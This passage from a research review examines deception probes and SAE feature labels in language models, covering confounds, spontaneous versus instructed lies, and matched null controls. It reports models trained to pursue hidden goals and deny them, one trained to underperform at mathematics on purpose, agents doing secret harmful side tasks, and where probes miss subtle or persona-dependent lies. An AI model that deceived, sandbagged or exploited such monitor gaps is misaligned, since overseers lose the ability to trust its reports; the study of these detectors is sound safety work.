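\text{both under the assistant prompt:}\quad & 2t + 2c\\
\text{both under the persona prompt:}\quad & 2t - 2c
\end{aligned}
$$

The Cooney probe's scores are what we would expect if $c$ is larger than $t$, so that whether the answer suits the prompt matters more than whether it is true. The Cundy probe's scores suggest that $c$ is much smaller than $t$, possibly because its training data pair true and false answers to the same system prompt and question. But the Zou probe did better under the persona prompt than under the assistant prompt, the opposite of what a positive $c$ would predict, so this explanation does not work for every probe.

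### Testing three confounds

von Klinski and colleagues then built a separate test for each of three possible confounds. In every test, a probe that followed the confound would rank false answers above true ones:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and nearly all the previous answers were false. This makes another false answer more likely than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves it free to disagree with her. The model then gives either 42 or 13 as the answer.
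- **Compliance.** The system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 breaks this rule, "(13)", while the false one follows it, "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so the shape of the brackets does not reveal which answer is true.

These are the results for the same probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
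| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat version | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the older probes in the table preferred the false answer that followed the formatting rule. This shows that compliance can mislead them, but not that it caused their failures with personas. The Cundy probe had the lowest compliance score in the table and the best score of any older probe when both answers were given under the persona prompt. Breaking a formatting rule may affect the activations differently from breaking character. The compliance result also depends on the model, since the Cundy probe scored 0.989 on that test in Gemma 3.

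A high score on the likelihood test is not conclusive either. Each question in the quiz comes with the correct answer, so a probe could score well by detecting that the model's reply contradicts what the user just wrote.

The new probe uses the same kind of training data as the chat version of the Marks/Bürger probe, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one example, the model is instructed in the system prompt to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labeled as honest, although "No" follows the instruction and is far more likely.

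The new probe was trained against the likelihood and compliance confounds, so its perfect scores on both are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Persona belief is a better test because the training data contain no personas. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.999 on this test and the Marks/Bürger probe scored 0.000.

The score of 0.976 with both answers under the persona prompt is also impressive, but this test mainly sets truth against the same two confounds. The new probe was less reliable for some fictional personas, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

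A probe can pass all three tests and still fail with personas. In Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 when both answers were under the persona prompt. The researchers conclude that other confounds probably remain. One possibility is that the model answers "Did you lie?" from the persona's point of view. A conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real is lying in the sense that he is contradicting his own beliefs. The test with Nora might miss this because its system prompt describes her belief without requiring the model to adopt it.

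### Honest texts that look deceptive

A deception probe should also stay inactive when a model writes something false without trying to mislead anyone. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested the two Goldowsky-Dill probes from the tables above on several kinds of harmless text from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Kind of text | Example | Share flagged as deceptive |
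|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Calling the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated" | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Describing the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's false excuse | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | A farmer claims that the human eye can see evil spirits | 4% (RepE), 96% (Roleplay) |
| Visiting alien | An alien describes the largest country on Earth | Below 36% |
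| Translation or paraphrase | Translating an employee's false claim to be ill | Below 36% |

The probes flagged recitals but not translations, though both repeat someone else's lie, so they cannot simply be detecting that a text is about lying. But the published translation is in Spanish and ends with a comment in English about its tone, while the recital consists only of the lie. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the whole reply, so such differences could also explain the result.

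The low rate for the alien is only weak evidence that the probes can handle role-play. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so there is no falsehood to detect. High rates can also mislead because they depend on the threshold, as they did for the harmfulness probes. Computing the AUROC between recited and real lies would show whether the probes still rank the real ones higher.

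The peasant example also shows why the definition matters. Gupta and colleagues count his statements of false beliefs as honest, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's as lies. A probe that flags both men is wrong by the first definition and right by the second. Someone who wants to protect users from false medical advice might prefer a probe that flags the physician, but a probe for detecting models that secretly pursue their own goals should not flag him.

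### Does the system prompt matter because it captures intent?

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training choices matter most. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts, the facts that followed, the layer and the tokens the probe used. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

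They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, which depends on the instruction and not on whether the statement is about whales or history. Jayabahu argues that the same figure shows only that different prompts produce different probes, not that any of them detects intent. All the probes were scored on the same fixed data, so the variance comes from differences between the probes. A probe that had only learned to recognize an instruction's wording would also depend heavily on the prompts and hardly at all on the facts.

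Jayabahu provides some support for this interpretation. In one experiment, the model's replies did not state the secret number, so none could be a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. They may also detect intent, but this result does not show that they do.

The best evidence for the first interpretation comes from prompts about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or lying under pressure. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the probe built from the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, while the one built from prompts about lying under pressure reached 0.697. Choosing the best specialized probe for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797.

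Some of this improvement could come from luck, because the researchers picked the best of many probes after seeing the results. To check, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The specialized probes therefore detect different things, although these need not be different intentions.

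One of the standard probe's mistakes suggests it may respond to the role the model is playing. The model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answered a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would be the same reversal as in the game with allies and rivals.

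### Lies that nobody asked for

A safety monitor mainly needs to catch lies that no one requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studied probes trained on DolusChat, the dataset also used for the Cundy probe. In DolusChat's scenarios, a model has information it might have reason to conceal, such as a security failure at the company it works for.

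The probes had an overall AUROC of 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But most of the deceptive answers in the test came from models that had been told to deceive. Only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive answers and 4% of the larger model's came without that instruction.

They then compared the scores of deceptive and truthful answers to the same question. The deceptive answer scored higher in 90% to 100% of cases when the deception was prompted, but in only 53% to 72% when it was spontaneous. Chance would be 50%. At the threshold the researchers used, the probes flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

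The mix of test cases had hidden this weakness. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.99 for the 96% of lies that are prompted and 0.72 for the other 4%, its overall AUROC is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.72, or about 0.98.

The spontaneous lies were also much subtler than the prompted ones. Many misled by euphemism or omission, and some revealed almost as much as the truthful answer. In one, a model disclosed that explosives had passed through its checkpoint, using nearly the same words as the answer labeled truthful. Even a perfect lie probe would struggle with such pairs. A fairer comparison would match prompted and spontaneous lies by how much they conceal.

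*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B. The spontaneous lies came from scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged which answers were deceptive.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
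| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous deception may generalize better because its traces are subtler. Another explanation is that instructed deception is easier to detect because the instruction reveals the label, so a probe could score 0.999 without being good at detecting lies. The 0.918 may also be slightly inflated, because it is the best result from several choices of tokens.

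Instructed and spontaneous deception seem to have something in common. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. But probes trained on instructed examples to detect fabrication and omission identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They classified over 99% of honest answers correctly, so their main error was probably classifying deceptive answers as honest.

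### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

The strongest evidence for lie probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", its term for lies in the simple sense defined above. Its dataset, FIBS, contains about 163,000 transcripts from 28 groups of sources. Half are honest and half deceptive, with controls for length and number of messages.

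Most of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, such as "Did you answer accurately?" This creates four cases:

| Earlier answer | Reply to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Lie |
| False | Yes | Lie |
| False | No | Honest |

In this crossed design, if the four cases are equally common, neither the earlier answer nor the final word alone predicts the label, so a probe has to combine the two.

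At test time, the researchers often inserted both "Yes" and "No" as replies to such a question and compared the probe's score for each reply. This comparison cancels out anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as the topic or the system prompt.

The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The comparison slightly favors the probes because the monitors could not see the system prompt, while the agent's activations may contain information about the secret instructions. But a probe that detected only those instructions would also have flagged the agent before it began the side task, and the researchers counted such flags as errors.

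In these scenarios, the transcript shows what the agent did. For their other tests, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues looked for lies that depend on what the model believes.

In one test, researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to another answer. If the model followed the hint and then said that it would have given the same answer without help, it was lying. The best probes detected these lies nearly perfectly in all but the smallest models. But someone who knew the subject could sometimes guess which answers came from the hint, because those answers would often be wrong.

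Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China sometimes repeat false official positions. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The labels are easier to infer from the transcript here than in the other tests, because a language model assigned them by reading the answers, and the researchers kept only answers it considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. A probe could do well by recognizing the style of official statements.

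The most convincing test used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. One, for example, makes up citations in answers about AI safety. It is lying when it denies having that goal, but the same denial is true when it comes from a model with a different goal. In one such comparison, with the models' reasoning removed, a probe distinguished lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Surface cues could not explain this result, because the visible text had the same form in both cases.

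Only one of the models was trained to deny that particular goal, so the probe might detect a rehearsed denial. This seems less likely than it would for a probe trained on these models' denials, because FIBS consists mainly of ordinary lies that contradict something earlier in the transcript.

The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two replies worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. The probes may be detecting the same information that the model would use to answer the question.

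Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues argue that the probe's failure on the mathematics model may not be an error, because the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues, who created seven of the eight models, also discuss the concern that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to contradict. But this argument could apply to any failure, so it needs independent evidence. When Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues added an example of the model's hidden behavior to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the transcript then contained evidence of the lie, so the result does not show that the probe can detect a belief that the text does not reveal.

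The eighth model promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials and 2% of its honest ones, though most flags could still be false alarms if lies were rare. With free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the same false denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, testing a model in a harmless persona could miss a goal that appears only in another persona.

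## How is a matched null built, and what can it not show?

A researcher can build a matched null, in which the label is wrong but the confounds remain, in five steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough to test. For the invented fiction feature, it could be "this feature is more active on deceptive texts than on honest texts from the same source".
2. List the confounds, such as source, topic, length, position and token frequency.
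3. Break the link between the feature and the concept while leaving the confounds in place. One way is to shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among texts that share a source and have similar lengths. Another is to match each deceptive text with an honest one that resembles it in these respects.
4. Rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled or matched texts, including any step that chose the best feature, layer or threshold.
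5. Compare the real score with the scores from step 4.

In the earlier example, 1% of all texts and 9% of the fiction texts were deceptive. The feature was active on 100 texts, all of them fiction, and nine of those were deceptive. If the researcher shuffles the labels across the whole collection, an average of one of the 100 active texts will be deceptive, and nine or more will be deceptive in about one in a million shuffles. Shuffling within each source instead gives an average of nine (the matched expectation) and usually between 4 and 14, so the observed count of nine is typical.

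Matching texts on a continuous confound, such as length, requires deciding how much two texts can differ and still count as matched. Grouping texts into narrower ranges reduces the differences within each group but leaves some texts without a match.

### The best of 16,384 features

Step 4 is easy to skip. If an SAE has 16,384 features, none related to deception, and a researcher tests each at the 1% level, about 164 will pass. If the features are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best one will typically score about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. That score would be strong evidence for a feature chosen in advance, but chance alone produces it when the researcher picks the best of 16,384.

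The remedy is a null of maxima, which keeps only the highest score among all the features after each shuffle, so the real winner has to beat other winners. Shuffling the texts' labels does not change which features tend to be active together, so this null also allows for correlations between features. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}}{B + 1}$$

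The added 1 counts the real labels, which are one of the possible arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.005 for 200 shuffles. A null built from the maximum across features in each shuffle can reach the 5% level with 19 shuffles. Testing each feature separately and dividing the 5% level by the number of features, 16,384, would require at least 327,679 shuffles.

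The number of possible arrangements also limits how small the p-value can be. Five matched pairs allow only 32 ways of assigning the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/32, or about 0.03, no matter how many times the researcher shuffles them.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared introspective answers with recipes and repair instructions and got the smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles. The largest difference in average activity was 31.55, while the largest differences in the shuffles averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. Comparison with these shuffled maxima can also provide evidence for features other than the one with the largest difference. The feature that ranked first by their main score had a difference of 11.87, far above the null's 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34.

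This test uses the raw difference because standardizing it would have been misleading. Standardizing divides each feature's difference by the spread across all features. After the labels are shuffled, nearly all the differences are noise, so the spread is tiny and the largest standardized score can be higher than with the real labels.

However, the shuffle moved answers individually, and the model had given 100 answers to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so splitting them between the groups makes chance differences look smaller than they are. Moving all the answers to a prompt together would have been fairer. A difference of 31.55 would probably still exceed chance under that test, but one of 4 might not.

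### Matching can widen or reverse a difference

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that an SAE's dominant features, the quarter with the largest shares of its activity, have less accurate labels than the rest. A label's accuracy is how often a language model, given only the label, correctly orders three passages by the feature's activity. Dominant features are also active more often, which could explain the gap. To check, the researchers ranked each SAE's features by how often they were active and paired each dominant feature with a less dominant one of similar rank. They dropped any feature without a partner within a set distance.

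| Maximum difference in rank | Dominant features kept | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | All | −1.59 | −2.30 to −0.89 |
| 20 percentiles | 86% | −2.00 | −2.85 to −1.16 |
| 10 percentiles | 70% | −2.07 | −3.07 to −1.07 |
| 5 percentiles | 55% | −2.45 | −3.67 to −1.24 |

Frequency does not explain the gap, since matching on it did not shrink the gap. The gap was larger after matching, but the intervals overlap, so the increase is less certain. The strictest matching also dropped 45% of the dominant features, so the gap may have changed only because the remaining features differed from the dropped ones.

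One way to find out is to rerun the original comparison on only the items that have a match. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) did this in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, which studied whether language models select the same sentences of a web page that readers highlight. Readers tend to highlight long sentences near the start, so the researchers compared each highlighted sentence with others on the same page that had a similar position and length. When asked to select the most important fifth of the sentences, GPT-5.4 selected 38.4% of the highlighted ones and 19.9% of their matches. With each page counted equally, the gap was 19.6 percentage points.

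They then also matched sentences by how much vocabulary each shared with the rest of the page, and the gap fell to 0.174. But fewer highlighted sentences had a match, and the original matching gave a gap of 0.183 for those that did. Vocabulary therefore accounted for only 0.009 of the drop, and the change in the sample accounted for the other 0.013.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found a comparison that reversed. Mahale studied circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that supposedly carry out a particular task. Analysts who make different but defensible choices can find different circuits, so Mahale tried thousands of combinations of choices on one task in GPT-2. A fixed rule turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a statement about where in the model the task takes place and how many components it involves. The table shows how often two circuits led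 to different statements, compared with random sets of connections of the same sizes:

| Connections in each circuit | Discovered circuits | Random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs, whatever their sizes | 73% | 68% |
| All pairs of the same size | 27% | 42% |

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones. Across all pairs they looked less stable, but nearly half of the sets had 1,000 or more connections. A random set that large touches all 156 of the model's components, so it always leads to the same statement.

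Giving the random sets the same sizes as the discovered circuits was not enough, because the first comparison still paired small circuits with large ones. The second average doesn't show that discovered circuits were more stable than random sets up to 200 connections but less stable from 500 to 2,000. More than half of the same-size pairs had just 10 connections each, so the smallest circuits largely determined the overall result.

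### Shuffled labels or random directions?

A claim that a model uses a certain direction needs a null made of other directions. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) compares two ways of choosing them.

The experiment added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions by stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The cue made the three main models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned it in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model still uses the cue when it explains its answer.

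To find a direction for the cue, Eftekharizadeh ran each question $i$ twice, with the cue naming a different wrong option each time, and recorded the activations $h_i$. If the options are A and B, the difference is approximately

$$h_i(B) - h_i(A) \approx \beta_B - \beta_A$$

Fitting one vector $\beta$ for each option gives a direction for every possible swap. In Llama 3.2 3B, these vectors explained about 95% of the variance in the differences on held-out questions. Removing the direction from the activations shifted the model's prediction for the start of its explanation by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This was the largest such effect in the study.

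| Null | How to build it | What it tests | Result in Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | Draw random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations | Whether any typical direction has this effect | The cue direction had a larger effect in all three runs |
| Shuffled-label | Scramble which options the cues named, then fit the vectors again | Whether the fitting procedure finds an influential direction without the correct labels | The shuffled directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect |

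Under a rule fixed in advance, the cue direction would count as specific only if the null reproduced clearly less than half of the effect. It failed this test, although it would have looked specific if Eftekharizadeh had compared it only with the random directions.

Removing a direction subtracts only the activations' component along it, so two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the shuffled directions typically subtracted 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as removing the cue direction, so the comparison was fair in this respect.

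In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the cue direction passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along it with that component's value under the other cue. But these edits were about three times as large as those for the shuffled directions and 12 times as large as those for the random ones, which could explain the larger effect.

Eftekharizadeh interprets a failed control as meaning only that use is "not established", not that the model ignores the cue.

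### Testing the control itself

A researcher who has controlled for position may assume that position can no longer explain the result. Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested this kind of assumption by creating artificial selections of sentences that depended only on position and length. Readers' highlights played no part in them, so any effect that a comparison reported was a false positive. The researchers did this 200 times for each of four artificial confounds, at a threshold that should give false positives 2.5% of the time:

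| What the comparison controls for | Strong confound | Realistic confound, two versions | No confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 36.5% | 28.0%, 20.5% | 5.0% |
| Length only | 100% | 4.5%, 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Both, in broad groups | 13.0% | 5.5%, 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Both, by matching individual sentences | 4.5% | 5.5%, 7.0% | 5.5% |

Controlling for position alone gave false positives in 20.5% to 36.5% of the runs that had a confound. Matching individual sentences gave far fewer, but the rate was still about two to three times the nominal 2.5%. A researcher can allow for this by setting the threshold from the scores of the artificial selections. In one such set, 97.5% of the scores were below 0.054, so the real gap of 0.196 is well beyond what position and length would produce.

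They also ran a positive control to check whether the comparisons could detect a real effect. They added artificial effects of 0.25 and 0.50, and every comparison detected them every time. A text-compression tool in the same study had a gap of only 0.038, with an interval that included zero. Because the control covers only large effects, it does not show that the comparison could reliably detect one that small.

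The same method would work for the "deception" label. A researcher could create artificial features that are active on randomly chosen fiction texts, or mainly on long texts, and run the full test on them. If more than a few pass as deception features, the test does not control for source or length well enough.

### When the null contains the concept

Controlling for more properties can make a matched null worse. If a property is part of the concept or a consequence of it, holding it fixed removes some of what the researcher is looking for, an error called overmatching.

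Suppose a researcher compares deceptive texts only with honest texts that also contain a false statement. The comparison is then mainly between lies and honest mistakes, which is good if "deception" means an intent to mislead. But if the label only means that a text would mislead its reader, the comparison removes most of the relevant difference, and a good feature could fail the test.

It can be hard to decide which properties to match. Nakayashiki and Watanabe note that readers may really prefer sentences that contain a page's central vocabulary. If so, matching on vocabulary removes part of the behavior the study was meant to measure. They reported the gap with and without this match, which shows how much the conclusion depends on it.

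Comparison items can also contain the concept by accident. Nakayashiki and Watanabe counted only the most highlighted 15% of sentences as highlighted, so about 30% of the comparison sentences had marks from at least two readers. This made differences look smaller. For one method, which selects sentences by how central they are to the page, the gap rose from 0.030 to 0.090 when the comparison sentences were limited to those that nobody had marked.

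The shuffled directions in Eftekharizadeh's experiment may have had a similar problem. If the cue can name only A or B, each difference between activations is either $v$ or $-v$, plus some noise. Shuffling the labels flips the signs at random, so the fitted vector is a small multiple of $v$ plus an even smaller amount of noise. After it is rescaled to length 1, it will usually point close to $v$ or $-v$, and removing either has the same effect. The null would then reproduce most of the effect even if the original direction were perfectly specific to the cue.

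The real experiment had up to seven options, so the shuffled directions would overlap less with the cue direction. But the fitting procedure still built them from differences between cues, so some of the 61–76% may come from cue information that remained in the null. Directions fitted to an unrelated change, such as a different name in the question, would make a cleaner comparison.

### Labels that beat every null

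A null can fail to control for a confound, as the WordNet controls did with variants of the same word. Even a label that outperforms every null may not describe what the model uses the feature for.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this with four SAEs, each trained on one layer, with two layers from Pythia-160M and two from Pythia-410M. For each feature, the researchers measured how often each token came next when the feature was active and divided that by the token's base rate. This ratio is a lift, which the paper calls enrichment. They labeled the feature with the token that had the highest enrichment, and the label passed if its enrichment exceeded 4.

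For each SAE, the researchers tried four nulls: a random direction, the most enriched feature's direction with its numbers scrambled, that same direction with noise added, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 nulls failed, with enrichment of at most 1.2. However, these nulls were easy to reject, and the researchers themselves write that the set "tests little". The features they scrambled or added noise to had enrichments of 137 to 187, and even the noisy copies kept almost none of that enrichment.

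They then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and tested, on new texts, whether the model used them to predict their tokens. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. Write $\Delta L_C$ for the rise where the feature's token came next and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ for the rise everywhere else. The test statistic is

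$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A feature counted as supported if $S_f$ was above 1.96 and the error on its own token rose. For comparison, the researchers matched each feature with three control features from the same layer that had similar activity but different labels, and tested these controls on the original feature's token.

The test supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The control rate is so low partly because a majority of each feature's three controls had to pass. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%, about what would be expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96. Both control rates are far below 45%, so enrichment is informative about what a feature does, but more than half of the highly enriched features failed the test.

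These percentages cover only 405 of the 600 features, mostly because the other features' tokens were too rare in the new texts. For 118 features, the token was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test texts. One article is not enough to tell whether such a feature responds to the name or to something else about the article. If the features with rare tokens count as failures, the share of features supported falls to 31%.

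The researchers also changed several definitions, including what counted as a feature's concept, after seeing their first results. Under the original definitions, 46% of the features and 7% of the controls were supported, so the overall conclusion did not depend on these changes.

### Was the ablation test sensitive enough?

A feature could fail the test because the model does not use it to predict its token, or because the test missed a real effect. To estimate how often the test misses, the researchers needed directions known to affect the token's score. They used the score's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations raises the score fastest. Removing this direction from the activations should make the model worse at predicting the token.

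| SAE | Gradient directions detected | Removal hurt other tokens more | Enriched features supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

The positive control worked in the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the gradient directions overall. The test found a specific effect on the token for 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. If the features' effects were as easy to detect as the gradients', about 44% of the enriched features would have such an effect (0.40 / 0.90). The true share may be higher, because the gradient is the direction that most directly changes the token's score, so a feature's effect is probably harder to detect.

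The gradient was a bad positive control at layer 8 of the larger model. The test supported 42% of the enriched features but only 7% of the gradient directions, which were supposed to be certain successes. This is possibly because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, while removing a direction can be a large change. If the activations already point away from the gradient, removing that component can even help the model predict the token.

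The result also depends on the kind of intervention. When the researchers added each feature where it was normally inactive, 65% of the features made their token more likely, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the removal test. Only 30% failed both tests. But the addition test had no matched controls, so some of its successes may come from effects that any similar feature would have.

All of these labels are single tokens, which makes both the enrichment and the effect easy to measure. A label such as "deception" has no single token whose probability should change, so researchers would first have to decide how the feature should affect the model's output.

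### A label for when, not what

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that one intervention may not be enough, because the usual check, steering one feature at one strength, covers a single cell of a larger "steering grid". The full grid includes several strengths, several features changed together, and random directions that distort the activations by the same amount.

Their clearest example is the Gemma feature for "as an AI" disclaimers. Moderately reducing its strength lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The answers were otherwise about as varied and coherent as normal. Nobody could have predicted the switch to "we" from the label "AI self-disclaimer".

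A similar feature in a small Qwen model gave these results:

| Change in strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Steering the feature in either direction made disclaimers rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, strengthening the feature should have kept them common. At +500, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. This result is harder to interpret than Gemma's, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The detector that the researchers describe as standard, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the 96 answers at +500.

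They also used matched nulls for the interventions. Suppressing three of Qwen's features together sometimes produced recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in place of the content. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations about equally. It happened in none of the 360 answers where they suppressed other groups of three features, matched for the size of the edit.

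The original three features therefore had an effect that most edits of that size do not. But editing the other groups more often made answers break down into repetition or very short text (8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original three). A researcher who measured only this kind of breakdown would have concluded that the original three features were less important.

It is not known how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features for a second coherent style and found no other clear case. But the steering strengths that changed Qwen's style also made its text repetitive, so the screen could easily have missed cases.

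## What evidence should a safety-relevant label carry?

Suppose a company wants an alarm that goes off when its AI assistant deceives a user. One of its researchers finds the hypothetical feature from the earlier examples, which has the automatically generated label "deception". The researcher doesn't yet know that the feature actually responds to dialogue in fiction.

### Writing the claim down first

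The claim "This is a deception feature" is too vague to test. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to first state the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly, and, for a causal claim, the intervention. To test whether the feature detects deception, researchers could estimate the chance that a deceptive response scores higher on it than an honest one from the same source. To test whether the assistant uses the feature, they could estimate how much the share of deceptive responses changes when they set the feature to zero while the assistant writes.

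Both quantities depend on what counts as deceptive. In a checklist, Gupta and colleagues ask for a measurable definition of one to three sentences, a list of what it excludes, and two to five other explanations for the same pattern. The researcher might define a deceptive response as one that asserts something the assistant denies when it has no incentive to lie. This definition excludes misleading omissions. The other explanations could be fiction, text about lying, false statements of any kind, and disobeying an instruction.

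Eftekharizadeh adds that researchers should decide in advance which results would count against the claim. In the experiment with misleading expert cues, Eftekharizadeh used one group of questions to build each method, another to settle choices such as the layer, and a third to test the result once. If a method failed the final test, Eftekharizadeh could not replace it with another, because someone who keeps trying methods will eventually find one that passes. For the deception feature, researchers might decide that the label fails if the AUROC is below 0.8 in any source. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing it early keeps them from picking one the feature happens to meet.

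### Narrowing the label

The easiest check to run is the labelling rule from *Beyond Token Scale*, which requires a concept to explain at least six of a feature's ten strong passages better than any surface rule does. A language model judges this without being given the type of SAE, the feature's number or the activation strengths. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE, 172 passed as concepts, compared with 348 from the SAE that averages over many tokens.

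However, a surface rule counts only if it explains at least eight of the ten passages. If the word "whispered" explains seven and deception explains six, the judge could still choose deception. A label that passes should therefore qualify only for further tests.

The next step is to choose negatives that separate deception from each of the other explanations:

| Comparison | Result | Narrower label |
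|---|---|---|
| Lies and honest lines, both from fictional dialogue | Similar scores | "dialogue in fiction" |
| Lies and honest reports about fraud | Similar scores | "text about deception" |
| Lies and obvious sarcasm or honest mistakes | Similar scores | "false statements" |
| Lies and honest answers, both after an instruction to deceive | Similar scores | "an instruction to deceive" |
| Lies that follow an instruction and true answers that break one | True answers score higher | "disobeying an instruction" |
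| Invented facts and misleading omissions | Only the inventions score high | "fabrication" |

"Similar" means similarly high. If both groups score low, the feature has missed the lies and the label fails. The invented feature would fail the comparison in the first row, and the researcher should rename it. But the new name is also a claim, and the researcher chose it after seeing the results, so it needs a test on fresh texts. The remaining steps apply only to a feature that passes every comparison.

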